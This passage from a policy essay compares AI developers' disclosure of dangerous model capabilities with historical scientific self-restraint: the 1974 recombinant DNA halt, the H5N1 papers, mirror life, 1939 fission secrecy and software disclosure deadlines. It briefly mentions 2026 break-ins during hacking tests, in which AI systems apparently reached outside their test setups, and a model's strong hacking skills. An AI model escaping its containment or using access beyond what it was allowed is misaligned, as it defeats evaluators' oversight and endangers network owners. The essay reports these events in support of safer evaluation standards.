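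Her new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes. Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, and several outside groups have signalled that they want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

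The administration has also begun to ask for more reporting. On 9 October its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. The details were still unsettled a month later, when the task force discussed national standards for reporting incidents and sharing cybersecurity information, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The task force also considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and other essential services to report attacks without fear of legal trouble.

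The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already gives these businesses some protection when they share information about digital threats with each other and with the government. The act expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it. If it lapses and a company finds signs of an AI-powered attack, its lawyers may advise that even a confidential warning is too risky.

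## What did earlier disclosures of dangerous findings lead to?

Biologists, physicists and security researchers had to decide what to do with dangerous findings long before AI developers did. Biologists have voluntarily halted some of their work three times, each time after a public warning or dispute. In 1939 physicists tried to agree to keep their findings on nuclear fission secret, but failed because one team published. Security researchers now routinely threaten to publish software flaws to get companies to fix them.

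### Recombinant DNA, 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They often used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some feared that bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and give people cancer, though nobody had shown that this could happen.

Other biologists heard about the problem first. Paul Berg of Stanford postponed an experiment of this kind after colleagues objected, and a group of researchers asked the US National Academy of Sciences to investigate the hazards. In April 1974 Berg met seven colleagues at MIT, and Time's *Doomsday* reports that they promptly agreed to ask for a temporary ban.

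*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in *Science* on 26 July and also in *Nature*, asked researchers to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to assess the dangers. One type could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other involved DNA from animal viruses. The eleven signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and would be putting off these experiments themselves.

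Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It is hard to prove that every laboratory in the world complied, but the request was easy to follow because it covered only two types of experiment and would end with an international conference.

The conference took place at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, with 134 scientists according to Time, or 150 according to the National Library of Medicine. They agreed that most of the work, which had been halted for seven months, could resume with precautions that matched the risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into rules for the research it funded, and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

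Other laboratories were taking up the technique quickly, and Berg's committee could not have listed them all, so a private letter might have worked only among the few that already used it. Publication also brought in people the committee had not meant to involve. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT. According to Distillations, an interviewer asked Berg in 1977 whether he had made the right decision, and he said it had been right at the time, but he didn't know what he would say if he had to do it over again.

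### Bird flu, 2011–2013

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. The experiments suggested that a few mutations might let it spread more easily between people.

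Fouchier described his results at a scientific conference in September, before either team had published a paper. The US government then asked its biosecurity advisers to review both papers. In December the advisers recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the mutations and methods. Health officials and selected researchers would get the full version, so they could look for the same mutations in wild viruses.

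The plan failed because nobody had a system for deciding who should get the details. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that nobody could set one up quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American advisers looked at revised versions and changed their minds, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

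In January, 39 flu researchers announced that they would stop trying to make H5N1 spread more easily. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. The researchers already knew what the experiments involved, and many thought them worth doing. They stopped because of the public reaction, and said they wanted time to explain the benefits and let governments review their rules. Publicity therefore changed the consequences of continuing more than it changed the researchers' beliefs about the virus.

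The halt didn't settle whether anyone should do such experiments. The US government stopped funding some of them in 2014 and allowed funding again in 2017, after case-by-case review. In July 2026, about fifteen years after Fouchier's and Kawaoka's results, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) banned federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. The ban covers experiments like theirs, according to Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). It replaces rules from 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to stop funding ‘dangerous’ life sciences research*.

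### Mirror life, 2024–2026

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would do the opposite.

Not long ago, making mirror bacteria was a respectable goal. Ornes's *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* describes a February 2019 meeting where some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists chose mirror bacteria as a promising idea for the US National Science Foundation to fund. In the same year, Ornes adds, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began paying the biologist Kevin Esvelt to study biological risks, including those from mirror bacteria.

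In December 2024, Esvelt and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argued that a mirror bacterium could get past many of the body's defences, because immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. The immune system usually clears the ordinary bacteria that constantly enter through small breaks in the skin and gut, but mirror bacteria might multiply instead. Outside the body, the viruses that kill bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria could still find food, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on nutrients that have no mirror form. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

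Some of the scientists who gave the warning had hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four scientists leading a large mirror-cell project funded by the National Science Foundation. She told Scientific American (*Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that the practical uses that drew her group into the field were the reasons they were now terrified of it. So several of the people best able to do the work had agreed to give it up before the public heard of the danger.

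The 38 scientists went public because they thought the technology was at least ten years away, which left time to stop it. They wanted funders to refuse support and governments to consider new laws, and they asked other scientists for evidence that they were wrong. A private warning would not have reached a student who might take up the idea in 2030. But the public warning may also have shown someone who wanted to misuse the technology where to look. George Church, one of the 38, has said that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published research, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

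The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that several American funders have since said they won't pay for attempts to create mirror life. ECOticias names two of them, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy. A United Nations scientific board has described the risks as "extraordinarily high", and a UNESCO committee has called for a worldwide moratorium. The American ban of July 2026 explicitly includes mirror organisms.

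Scientists who signed the warning write in Think Global Health that, as far as they know, all work aimed at mirror bacteria has stopped. BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* also reports no known projects, though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded some, a few as recently as 2019. It is therefore hard to say how much work the warning stopped. Its influence on funders is clearer, because they adopted a policy that Adamala and colleagues had recommended.

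The halt has required little sacrifice so far, but it may become harder to maintain. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that in 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled a non-mirror synthetic cell from non-living parts. The cell could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. Such progress could eventually show researchers how to build a mirror version.

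Scientists also disagree about which research to limit. Some want to make a mirror ribosome, the machine that builds a cell's proteins, because it could help manufacture useful molecules. Others think this would bring scientists too close to creating mirror life. The biochemist David Perrin doubts the main argument against mirror life. He told BBC Science Focus that some mirror molecules provoke strong immune reactions in animals, and that several common antibiotics should work on mirror cells.

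No binding international ban exists, and the American policy does not prohibit privately funded work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary promises from scientists and funders, which could lead to laws.

### Nuclear fission, 1939

In January 1939 physicists around the world learned that a uranium atom splits when a neutron hits it. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that a bomb might be possible if each split released enough new neutrons to split more atoms. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whom he expected to be working on the same question. Szilard raised the idea of keeping the results secret because he feared that Germany would use them.

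By early March, Szilard had found in his own experiment that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. Joliot-Curie's team had found them too, and *Nature* published the team's paper on 18 March.

Szilard and his friends then proposed a compromise in which journals would record the date they received a paper but delay printing it. Physicists would keep the credit for being first without revealing their results to Germany. (Anthropic's hashes of unfixed software flaws in 2026 worked in a similar way.) Several American and British physicists were willing, but Joliot-Curie refused in April, arguing that news of the work had already spread. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate that each split released about 3.5 neutrons, which was higher than the true figure but made a chain reaction look quite possible. The teams in New York had also published by then.

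Secrecy would work only if every leading team withheld its results, so once one team refused, the others had no reason to continue. Two days after the second French paper, the German chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the German army that an explosive of enormous power might be possible. Germany might have recognized this possibility without the paper, since chemists in Berlin had discovered fission.

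A second attempt to limit publication of fission research succeeded in 1940, after the war had begun. American journals agreed to send papers on fission to a committee, which asked authors to hold back the sensitive ones. This time the scientists needed only a few editors to cooperate, and most of those editors had a reason to because of the war.

But early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, inferred from the lack of published fission research that the Americans were secretly building a bomb. He had searched American and British journals for responses to his own work on fission, found none, and noticed that the best-known researchers in the field had stopped publishing on it. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Soviet spies had already reported on the British project in 1941, so his letter may only have hastened a decision that Stalin would have made anyway.

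Google could stay quiet for a while about its break-ins in 2026 because outsiders didn't know whether it had looked for any. But Flyorov knew that the Americans had been working on fission, so he could learn something from the sudden lack of papers. Outsiders could also learn something if leading AI developers that normally publish test results with every new model all stopped at once.

### Software flaws and the fixed deadline

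A researcher who finds a flaw in a company's software can either publish it at once, which helps attackers, or tell only the company, which may ignore it. Many researchers now tell the company privately first and announce a date on which they will publish, whether or not the company has fixed the flaw.

Using data from the early 2000s, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* that once a flaw became public, a company's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose to nearly two and a half times what it had been. For example, if a company had a 1% chance each day of fixing a secret flaw, half of such flaws would be fixed within about 69 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, half would be fixed within about 27 days.

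Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software research, plotted raw data from one of the study's data sets on how long flaws stayed unfixed, and the curves did not fit the popular belief that publicity speeds up repairs. Such a plot can mislead because nobody has reason to publish a flaw early if the company fixes it quickly, so the flaws that stay private may include many of the easy ones. The study partly accounts for this by comparing a company's chance of patching before and after publication, but it can't rule out that researchers published some flaws when they expected a patch soon.

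Immediate publication also may not be best for users, even if it leads to faster repair. In the example, they might face 27 days in which every attacker knows about the flaw, instead of 69 days in which few do. A deadline for publication puts pressure on the company while the flaw is still mostly secret.

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If they release a patch in time, it normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it. Of the 376 flaws it reported under this deadline from 2019 to 2021, companies fixed 351, or 93%. They took 52 days on average in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. The deadline may not fully explain the high fix rate or the faster fixes, because the data had no comparison group without a deadline and most of the companies were large and had good security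 teams.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces the affected product and the deadline's expiry date within about a week of reporting a flaw, but gives no technical details. Other companies that build on the product then know that a patch is coming, and can see that everyone else knows too.

Companies whose products share a security flaw are in a position closer to that of AI developers. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) found in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* that companies fixed a flaw sooner when other companies shared it, including companies in different markets. One likely reason is that the first company to release a patch shows attackers where the flaw is, which leaves slower companies exposed.

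### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

The table compares the five cases with a dangerous capability in an AI model.

| Case | Who had to cooperate | Commercial stakes | Checking compliance | Remedy | Joint response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories in many countries | Low at first | Hard in private, easier once researchers published | Safer laboratories | Seven-month halt, then rules |
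| Bird flu | A few dozen researchers | Low | Possible through funders | Partial, through vaccines and monitoring | One-year halt |
| Mirror life | A small field and its funders | Very low | Possible through funders and suppliers | None that would work worldwide | No known work by 2026 |
| Fission | A few teams in rival countries | Low, but military stakes were high | Easy for silence, hard for secret work | None | Failed in 1939, succeeded among American journals in 1940 |
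| Software flaws | Usually one company | High | Easy, by testing the patch | A patch | Usually a fix before the deadline |
| AI capability | A few leading developers, with others months behind | Very high | Hard without inside access | Safeguards and restricted access, both imperfect | Some joint safety work, no joint pause |

Having few actors does not guarantee coordination. Szilard needed only a few teams to cooperate and failed to persuade them all, while Berg's request worked across far more laboratories. AI has few leading developers, but this may help less than it seems to if one of them refuses.

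Commercial stakes fit the pattern better. When Berg's letter appeared, Boyer had not yet co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. By 1977, teams in San Francisco and at Harvard were racing to copy the insulin gene, and the San Francisco team used a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet approved for the purpose. The team destroyed the material, but the public learned what had happened only months later. AI developers are already competing much as the insulin teams were in 1977, with far more money at stake.

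In biology, funders made it easier to get researchers to comply. Under the US Government's 2026 policy, institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report dangerous research even when someone else pays for it. If a federally funded project unexpectedly turns into dangerous research, the scientist in charge must stop it and report it within 24 hours. Failing to do so can mean losing federal life-science funding for up to five years. Leading AI developers don't depend on research grants, and their investors expect them to build more capable models.

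The Mint opinion article *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* lists five conditions behind the mirror-life halt: scientists agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money was involved, the community was small, no country was racing to be first, and the pioneers were willing to give up their own work. The article suggests that the halt might have failed if any one of these had been missing. A single case can't show that, and in 1974 many biologists stopped even though they thought the danger was manageable. The conditions may matter more for a permanent halt than for a seven-month one like that of 1974.

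AI clearly does not meet the second and fourth conditions, and it only partly meets the third. The first is disputed, since prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun dismiss the warnings. The fifth looks more hopeful because several heads of AI companies have asked for a slower pace, but unlike Adamala, none has offered to give up the work permanently.

Biologists could also give up the dangerous part of their work and keep nearly all the benefits. Sebastian Oehm, who helped write the mirror-life warning, told BBC Science Focus that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are very dangerous and not very useful. AI developers would find this separation harder. Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skills to general improvements in coding and reasoning, which its customers pay for. A developer could therefore refuse to train models specifically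 for hacking and still end up with one that is good at it.

The 90-day software deadline suits some AI findings better than others. If a tester finds a way around a model's safeguards, the developer can usually mitigate the problem in that time. It can't patch away a general ability, although network owners could use the time to prepare. A deadline also depends on the finder being free to publish. Anyone can buy a program and test it for flaws, but an outside tester needs the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model and may have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

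AI developers could still imitate the 1974 letter on a small scale. After the 2026 break-ins, for example, they could have publicly agreed not to run hacking tests on any system that might be able to reach the internet until evaluators agreed on a standard for containing the models. They would have paused one kind of experiment for a few months and continued all their other work. An outside evaluator could have checked the test systems without seeing how any company trains its models.
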